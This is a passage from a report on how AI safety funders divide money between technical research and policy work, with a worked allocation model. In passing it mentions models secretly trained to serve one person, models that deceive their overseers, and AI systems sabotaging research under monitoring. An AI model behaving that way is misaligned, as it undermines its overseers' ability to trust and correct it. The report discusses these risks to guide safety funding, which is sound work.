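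Seven or eight of its twelve priority areas are mainly policy, including oversight of AI in government, rules against mass surveillance, and the economics of a society in which people's work is worth much less. Two are mainly technical. One is finding "secret loyalties", where somebody has trained a model to serve a particular person without its users noticing. The other is building AI tools to help citizens follow and debate public affairs. Research on making AI agents obey the law is both technical and policy work, because someone has to decide what an agent should do with an order that looks legal but probably isn't.

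Longview told applicants not to drift into "adjacent issues like AI safety". This report still counts the call as AI safety because its broader definition covers serious misuse of AI, including using it to seize power. A funder that sorted its grants more strictly would leave this money out and report a larger technical share.

The call also shows that worries about backfiring extend to technical work. Longview warned that tools for detecting secret loyalties could give a government more control over how companies train their models, and it asked applicants to plan for that. In 2020, Muehlhauser had found backfiring to be a much less common problem in technical grants, but he was comparing policy with alignment research, not with tools for monitoring AI developers.

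Proposals that were partisan or aimed at elections weren't eligible. The call gives no reason, but American charities can't legally take part in election campaigns, so this limit probably comes from the law as well as from preference.

### The end of the public fund

Longview has stopped taking donations for the fund that made most of its public AI grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that running a public fund for several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million. Its last donations were due by 30 September 2026, and Longview plans to publish a final grant report later that year.

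This reason is about expertise, and it is believable. If Longview can direct $200 million a year through large donors, running a fund that raises $1.5 million from two thousand people is a poor use of a grantmaker's time. The downside is mainly for outsiders trying to track the money. Unless Longview starts publishing grants from its private funds, they will know less about its balance at $200 million a year than they did when it was much smaller.

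### The Long-Term Future Fund and the limits of small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund also takes money from the public, and anyone can apply for a grant. Townsend found that it was more likely than Longview's fund to support individuals and small, new projects. It also made a larger share of its grants in AI. Giving What We Can cites early-career researchers as a typical example of its recipients.

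The fund's managers have mostly attributed their limits to a lack of money. In August 2023 they appealed for donations, saying they had more applications worth funding than they could afford. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, complained that it had money but too few staff. The fund has also claimed an advantage in controversial work that other funders avoid to protect their reputations, which ought to help unusual policy projects.

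The fund's grants fit the first explanation better than the second. Between May 2023 and March 2024 it paid out a little over $5 million in about 140 grants, an average of less than $40,000. Much of the money paid for individuals to do research or train for it, usually on the technical side. The small size of the grants is probably a large part of the reason, since $40,000 can support one person studying neural networks for several months but can't pay for a Washington office with lawyers and people who know the congressional staff.

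Making many small grants also limits how carefully the fund can check each one. Townsend noted that it spent less time on each grant than Longview did, although it used a defined bar to keep its decisions consistent. Because policy grants can backfire, this limited checking gives the fund some reason to leave complicated ones to others, even if it thinks policy is as important as technical work.

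Townsend thought the fund's procedures had more room for improvement than Longview's, but found no good reason to prefer either fund for the next dollar. Giving What We Can planned to split the budget of its own catastrophic risks fund equally between them. One mostly backed institutions and the other individuals, so a donor to Giving What We Can's fund would support both.

### How the Future of Life Institute moved into policy

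The Future of Life Institute is the clearest case of a funder publicly changing direction. In January 2015 it published an open letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Elon Musk gave $10 million for this research. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly in computer science.

Even then it funded some policy work. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre at Oxford and Cambridge that would study AI strategy and policy. The round is usually described as a technical programme, which is mostly right, but this grant made up about a fifth of the money.

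By March 2023 the institute was calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. It argued that developers were competing to build systems that nobody could reliably understand or control, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't stop voluntarily. On this view, if competition leaves no time to use the results of safety research, funding more research won't be enough, and someone has to slow the competition down.

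The institute's later grants are broadly consistent with that. At least three of the four groups it funded through SFF in late 2023 worked on policy, and its $1 million for SFF's 2024 hardware round also served a policy aim. But it has continued to fund doctoral fellowships in technical safety.

The institute has probably moved further toward policy than its grants show, because it also runs its own campaigns and employs policy staff, whose salaries don't appear in a list of grants. It could afford this after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Musk's 2015 gift had been for research, so the change may partly reflect the greater freedom Buterin gave the institute to choose how to spend his money.

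### Schmidt Sciences funds science

Schmidt Sciences is the research philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. In early 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety because it thought researchers didn't understand the safety properties of today's AI systems well enough. In line with this, the projects went mostly to university computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, and covered subjects such as attacks on models and tests of what AI agents can do.

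The Schmidts' organisation exists to fund science, and its staff know how to judge research proposals, so its grants don't necessarily show that the Schmidts consider policy less useful. Eric Schmidt separately founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that makes recommendations on AI and national security. The group focuses mainly on American competitiveness rather than the kinds of harm discussed here, but it shows why one organisation's grants may be a bad guide to what its donors believe.

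### A government that pays for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from public, philanthropic and company backers, including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "urgent and under-resourced" challenges of the time and said it was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself.

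By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers, and the first round had selected 60 projects. All of the money was for alignment research, in fields including computer science and game theory, so the grants are consistent with the stated reason.

The institute's reason explains why it funds alignment, but its position in government explains why it leaves out policy. British ministers can propose laws themselves, so they don't need to fund outside groups to call for them, and government grant rules don't allow recipients to spend the money on lobbying. The institute also has to work with the companies whose models it tests, some of which are backing the Alignment Project. Private donors who copied the project's balance would be adopting limits that don't apply to them.

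### Which of these are judgements about risk?

Only some of these funders, including the Future of Life Institute, have argued that one kind of work reduces risk more than another. Longview has said that particular areas of policy are underfunded, a claim about the value of additional funding that could in principle be wrong. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute have argued that technical research is important, but people who favor policy work can agree with that. The Long-Term Future Fund's balance seems to follow mainly from the size of its grants and who applies.

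| Funder | Balance | Reason | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, public fund | AI grants all technical in 2023, all policy in 2024, both in 2025 | Projects with a clear public case that benefit from many donors; mostly about the kind of fund it was | Good for the 2024 grants, but they are very few |
| Longview, private funds and advice | Unknown; statements and hiring lean towards policy | Gaps that the largest donors leave, partly because of their legal or reputational limits | Impossible to judge from what Longview publishes |
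| Long-Term Future Fund | Mostly individuals and small projects, leaning technical | Shortage of money; willingness to back work others avoid | Good for the first reason, weaker for the second |
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly technical in 2015, mostly policy by 2023 | A judgement that competition between developers has to slow down | Good, though grants leave out its own campaigns |
| Schmidt Sciences | Technical | Poor scientific understanding of AI safety; expertise in funding research | Close, but says little about the value of policy |
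| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Technical | Alignment is urgent and short of money; a government body has other ways to affect policy | Close, within limits that private donors don't share |

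## Do the reasons justify the splits?

The funders' reasons justify favoring technical or policy work, but not any particular split. A funder should move money between the two until one more dollar would do equal good in either, so a reason for a particular split has to be about the value of that extra dollar. For example, a funder that believes models have started to deceive their overseers has a reason to think technical research matters, but can't tell from that alone whether to spend 30% or 60% of its budget on it. The right share also depends on what other people are paying for and how much the funder's staff can evaluate.

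### A funder with $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million and values technical and policy work equally. The good done by each rises with the logarithm of all the money it receives, as in Open Philanthropy's formula. Other donors already give $40 million to technical work and nothing to policy. If the funder gives *x* million to technical work, it wants to maximise:

ln(*x* + 40) + ln(100 − *x*)

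The next dollar does good in proportion to 1/(*x* + 40) on the technical side and 1/(100 − *x*) on the policy side. These are equal when:

*x* + 40 = 100 − *x*, so *x* = 30

The funder gives $30 million to technical work and $70 million to policy, which brings each to $70 million in total.

Someone who saw only this funder's grants could easily conclude that it thinks policy matters more. If they used the same formula but left out the other donors' $40 million, they would infer that it values policy 2.3 times as highly as technical work. An even split can mislead too. If the funder gave $50 million to each, technical work would have $90 million in total and policy $50 million, which makes sense only if the funder values technical work 1.8 times as highly as policy.

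Now suppose the funder has too few evaluators to give more than $20 million to technical work, and puts the other $80 million into policy. The next technical dollar would do a third more good than the next policy dollar (1/60 against 1/80), so the funder would move money back if it had more evaluators. Its technical giving has fallen by a third even though its preferences haven't changed.

For each departure from the best split, the last column shows how much of the field's $140 million would have to be lost, with the rest divided evenly, to produce an equally bad result.

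| Technical / policy grants | Technical total | Policy total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30M / $70M | $70M | $70M | none |
| $20M / $80M | $60M | $80M | $1.4M |
| $50M / $50M | $90M | $50M | $5.8M |
| $20M / $70M, with $10M unspent | $60M | $70M | $10.4M |

Under these assumptions, leaving $10 million in the bank loses about seven times as much value as spending it on the less valuable kind of work. The funder could still spend the money next year, so this overstates the loss unless time is short. If Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers does leave money unspent, that may matter more than a split that is off by ten percentage points.

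Hiring can raise the cap, but only gradually. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who hires for Coefficient Giving said that recent graduates often do well as generalist grantmakers. But a team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

### "Companies will pay for the research"

One argument for leaning towards policy goes like this:

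1. AI companies and governments already pay for technical safety research.
2. They won't pay for independent policy work, which might lead to rules that companies dislike.
3. The next dollar does more good where other people give less.
4. So philanthropists should lean towards policy.

In the example, the $40 million from other donors is the only reason the funder leans towards policy.

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, made many of the same points in a September 2025 review for Rethink Priorities. He thought companies spent significant amounts on safety research, while most of their policy spending went towards opposing safety regulation. Within policy, he considered advocacy more neglected than research, citing an estimate from LinkedIn data of three governance researchers for every advocate. But he said he had made no serious attempt to compare total funding for technical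 and policy work, so the figure most important to his argument is a guess.

*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 appeal to individual donors, reports that the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group with the legal freedom to lobby without limit spent $310,000. The post also claims to find only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made that year. A commenter named five more worth over $1 million each, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" wasn't the most robust way to count them. The gap seems real for lobbying, but much less so for policy work as a whole.

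American tax law makes it more expensive to fund lobbying than ordinary charity. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to an ordinary charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Donations to a lobbying group aren't deductible, so at the same cost the donor could give one only $658,750. Lobbying therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better gift. It may well do so, but donors should check before giving up the deduction.

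Dickens doubted in the comments that legal form explained much of the gap, because nearly all the advocacy groups he knew that were ordinary charities also needed money. He blamed the big funders' dislike of advocacy instead. But when he listed his five favourite groups in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), an Open Philanthropy grant investigator replied that the funder had recently recommended a grant to one of them, Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers.

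The best objection to the whole argument is that companies pay for the wrong research. Berger and Oehlsen argue that firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety and security. A company benefits much more from stopping its chatbot insulting customers than from finding out that its next model might deceive its overseers, especially if the discovery delays the launch. If only $10 million of the other donors' $40 million pays for research that a philanthropist would otherwise want to fund, the funder in the example should split its money almost evenly, with $45 million for technical work and $55 million for policy.

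A supporter of the argument can reply that independent policy work has no commercial buyer, so philanthropists should still lean somewhat toward it. I think that's right, but how far they should lean depends on how much company research would replace their grants, and none of these writers has measured that.

### Buying time

Dickens made a different case for policy in a 2024 essay. He argued that alignment research probably won't be finished before dangerous AI arrives, but that regulation could delay that arrival and give people more time to make AI safe. He was about 80% confident that policy was the more promising approach.

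He compared preventing extinction to voting. A vote matters only if it breaks a tie, and on his account a donation to alignment research matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. His median guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. But he was so unsure of both figures that their plausible ranges overlapped, which left some chance that a donation would make up the shortfall.

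He said he had chosen policy before building the model. With his made-up numbers, policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while assuming a roughly even chance of solving alignment without government help made research the better donation. The results vary so much that the model mostly shows how much the answer depends on one's initial pessimism about alignment.

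One commenter argued that the outcome might instead depend on a meeting at an AI company, held when AI systems begin to speed up AI development, where executives decide whether, say, 10% or 20% of their AI labour should work on alignment. If activists have led the executives to associate safety with the company's political enemies, they may choose the lower figure. The commenter wasn't sure that five bills like SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would be worth that loss of goodwill. They preferred to prepare for a pause campaign that would come later, when the danger would be more obvious and companies would have AI labour to redirect.

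Dickens said this argument had made him more uncertain. He also said it assumed that alignment was fairly easy, progress would be gradual enough to react to, and executives would be open to persuasion. The commenter accepted the assumption about gradual progress but thought the one about persuasion was trivial, since companies already have safety teams and must already discuss their budgets.

A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens wrote that "there is no good plan". He didn't expect a pause campaign, milder regulation or alignment research to work, and thought that if humanity survived, it would be by luck. He still preferred campaigning for a pause because the alternatives seemed worse, though he admitted he had no strong argument for this. He had also become more worried about problems besides alignment, such as misuse and the treatment of animals, and a delay would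 give people time to work on those too.

This position is honest, but it doesn't help a funder much in setting a budget. If the next dollar does almost nothing for either technical or policy work, a small error in estimating its effect on either one can reverse the recommendation.

### The case for technical money

The best answer to Dickens is that alignment research may not have to reach a finished solution to be useful. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who had previously run Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking, was fairly optimistic that people could use early, limited AI systems to help control and align the next generation, which would help with the one after that. On this view, researchers first need methods good enough to get useful work out of an AI system they don't fully trust. That is much easier than solving alignment for a superintelligence,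 so a modest grant has a better chance of making a difference.

Such research is also easier now that real models show some of the predicted misbehaviour. If companies also have little incentive to pay for it, philanthropists can fund tractable work that would otherwise be underfunded.

The plan's obvious weakness is that the early systems might be misaligned and help only with making AI more powerful. Cotra thought this was possible, though not the most likely way for the plan to fail. She hoped that companies would have to disclose such a failure widely enough to cause a slowdown. She also said that if AI were about to go from automating its own research to being vastly superhuman within a year, she would want that transition to take at least ten times as long. Her defence of technical work is therefore compatible with using policy to buy time.

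### Is research the safer gift?

If policy grants are more likely to do harm, as Muehlhauser worried in 2020, a cautious funder should choose research when the two otherwise look equally promising.

If the risk of harm halves the value of every policy dollar in the $100 million example, the funder should give about $53 million to technical work and $47 million to policy. Even with this large discount, policy gets nearly half the money because other donors already support technical work.

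Technical grants can backfire as well. Dickens's main example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came with a seat on the board. He thinks the seat probably helped the board dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but Altman returned and the safety-minded directors lost their places. In his view, the grant made OpenAI richer without making it safer. In his 2025 review, Dickens adds that demonstrations of what AI can do may encourage people to build it faster.

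For policy, he argued that the risk is smaller than many people think. His research found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, though the good evidence came from nationwide protests, and some evidence suggested that violent ones backfire. He inferred that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either, but admitted he had no direct evidence for this. The protest studies also don't address the worry about AI executives, since a march could win over the public and still make a company less willing to listen.

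Dickens was less worried about flawed laws, because legislators can amend them. His brief review of historical cases suggested that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, but he also found examples of the opposite.

Dickens also argued that advocates have to take the risk at some point, since nobody can pass a policy without advocating for it. Waiting makes sense only if later advocacy would be less likely to backfire. The commenter on his 2024 essay believed something close to that, expecting the case for a pause to be easier to make once the danger is obvious. Dickens answered that it may be too late by then.

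The risk of backfiring also varies a lot within policy work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) tells donors not to support an organisation that advocates policies they consider bad. Choosing between groups this way is a better response to the risk than cutting the whole policy budget, but it requires someone to judge each group's proposals and tactics. A funder with few policy experts may therefore still have a good reason to give more to research.

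### Why neither should starve

Technical and policy work can also make each other more valuable. Safety methods do little good unless companies adopt them, which policy can require, but a requirement does little good if nobody knows how to meet it. This is a strong reason for funders not to neglect either, but it gives them very little guidance on how much each should get.

The $100 million example shows why. Maximising ln(*x* + 40) + ln(100 − *x*) gives the same answer as maximising the product:

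(*x* + 40) × (100 − *x*)

In the product version, technical and policy work multiply each other's effects, and each is worthless without the other. The best split is still $30 million and $70 million, so a funder can't justify moving away from it just by pointing out that the two kinds of work depend on each other.

The funder would need to know the right ratio of technical to policy work. If each dollar of policy work could make use of exactly two dollars of technical work, the field's $140 million should be split into about $93 million for technical work and $47 million for policy. The funder would then give about $53 million to technical work and $47 million to policy. If the ratio were reversed, it would give about $7 million to technical work and $93 million to policy. None of the funders discussed here has published an estimate of this ratio, and it probably changes as the technology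 and laws change.

Fixed proportions would also make the shortage of evaluators much worse. With technical grants capped at $20 million, technical work would have $60 million in total. If policy needed half as much, only $30 million of policy grants would be useful, and the funder would have no good use for the remaining $50 million. Hiring technical evaluators would then be worth far more than finding another policy group.

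Dickens's preferred policy eventually depends on technical work, even if some policies might not. He thinks METR's capability tests would help governments to pause AI when a warning sign appears but have little relevance to an unconditional pause now. His goal, though, is a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. Researchers would have to find that proof, and governments would need ways to check that nobody was breaking the ban in the meantime.

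The argument also doesn't require every funder to support both technical and policy work. Schmidt Sciences can pay only for science without leaving policy work short of money, as long as other donors pay for policy. But a specialist needs to know what other funders are doing, and private grant lists make that harder.

### When AI systems do the research

According to Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, every major AI company plans to use AI to make more powerful AI safe. Dickens is sceptical of this approach, which he calls "bootstrapping". He argues that even someone 90% confident in it should want a backup plan. But he doubts that a satisfactory one exists, and he wouldn't spend the next philanthropic dollar looking for one.

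Cotra, then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, thought funders should prepare to pay for AI labour as well as researchers. Coefficient Giving already paid for ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for many grantees. She suggested tracking that spending separately and repeatedly testing whether AI could do the grantees' work. If AI became very good at mathematics, for example, the technical team might shift towards more mathematical research. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute was a move in that direction, though automation may not have been the reason.

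Cheaper research is not necessarily a reason to give technical work a larger share. If AI makes every technical dollar go ten times as far, the logarithmic formula becomes:

ln(10 × technical total) = ln 10 + ln(technical total)

The extra ln 10 is the same whatever the funder does, so the next dollar does no more good than before. The funder gets much more research for its money but has no reason to change the split. The technical share should rise only if AI also slows the fall in returns, perhaps because funders no longer run out of good researchers. Even then, Cotra suggested, there may be limits, because deep theoretical problems may need several insights in sequence, and a hundred AI systems working at once can't start on the third until one has found the second.

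Automation has a clearer effect on timing. Suppose a year of a researcher's work costs $200,000 today and an AI system will soon do the same work for $20,000. A $10 million grant would buy 50 years of work now or 500 later, so a funder should hesitate to pay now for anything that can wait. But the best models might not be for sale by then. Cotra expected them to be available at first, because companies would be competing closely, but thought a company with a large lead might keep its best systems to itself. The price of computing could also rise sharply. She suggested that funders protect themselves by owning chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia.

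A funder might also be too slow to act. Cotra didn't think Open Philanthropy's usual layers of approval would suit a decision to spend $1 billion on AI labour. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its approval process, but approving ordinary grants quickly doesn't necessarily make it ready for a purchase of that size.

Some research can't wait because people need it before they can rely on AI labour. This includes ways to catch an AI system sabotaging its work and to check results that no human could have produced. In a May 2026 recruiting post, Coefficient Giving reported that many employees at leading AI companies expected full automation of AI research within a year or two. The projects it wanted to start included better monitoring of models' written reasoning. If those employees are right, technical grants that make AI labour trustworthy have become more valuable, and slow projects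 that AI could soon repeat have become less valuable.

Policy may matter even more, because Cotra thought lack of effort was the most likely reason for the companies' plan to fail. She imagined a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people assigning only 100 of them to safety. Raising that share from 0.1% to 1% would add the equivalent of 900 people. A philanthropist would have to pay the market price for that much labour, while a rule or a public commitment might redirect it for far less.

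Such a rule would be difficult to write. Cotra pointed out that someone would have to define safety research, and that inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to tell whether a company was really doing it. A contract between companies to set aside computing power for safety could break antitrust law. She wanted companies to report how much human and AI labour they devoted to safety, and to increase that labour steadily to avoid a sudden change under pressure.

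Some policy work will take years however good AI becomes. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new organisations need time to earn policymakers' trust, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. Cotra similarly argued that AI could help draft an agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would still have to meet and accept it, and they might need years to get used to the idea of a treaty before they would consider one. Funders who expect AI to do much of the alignment research should therefore pay for this kind of policy work now, even if they plan to spend most of their money on AI labour later.
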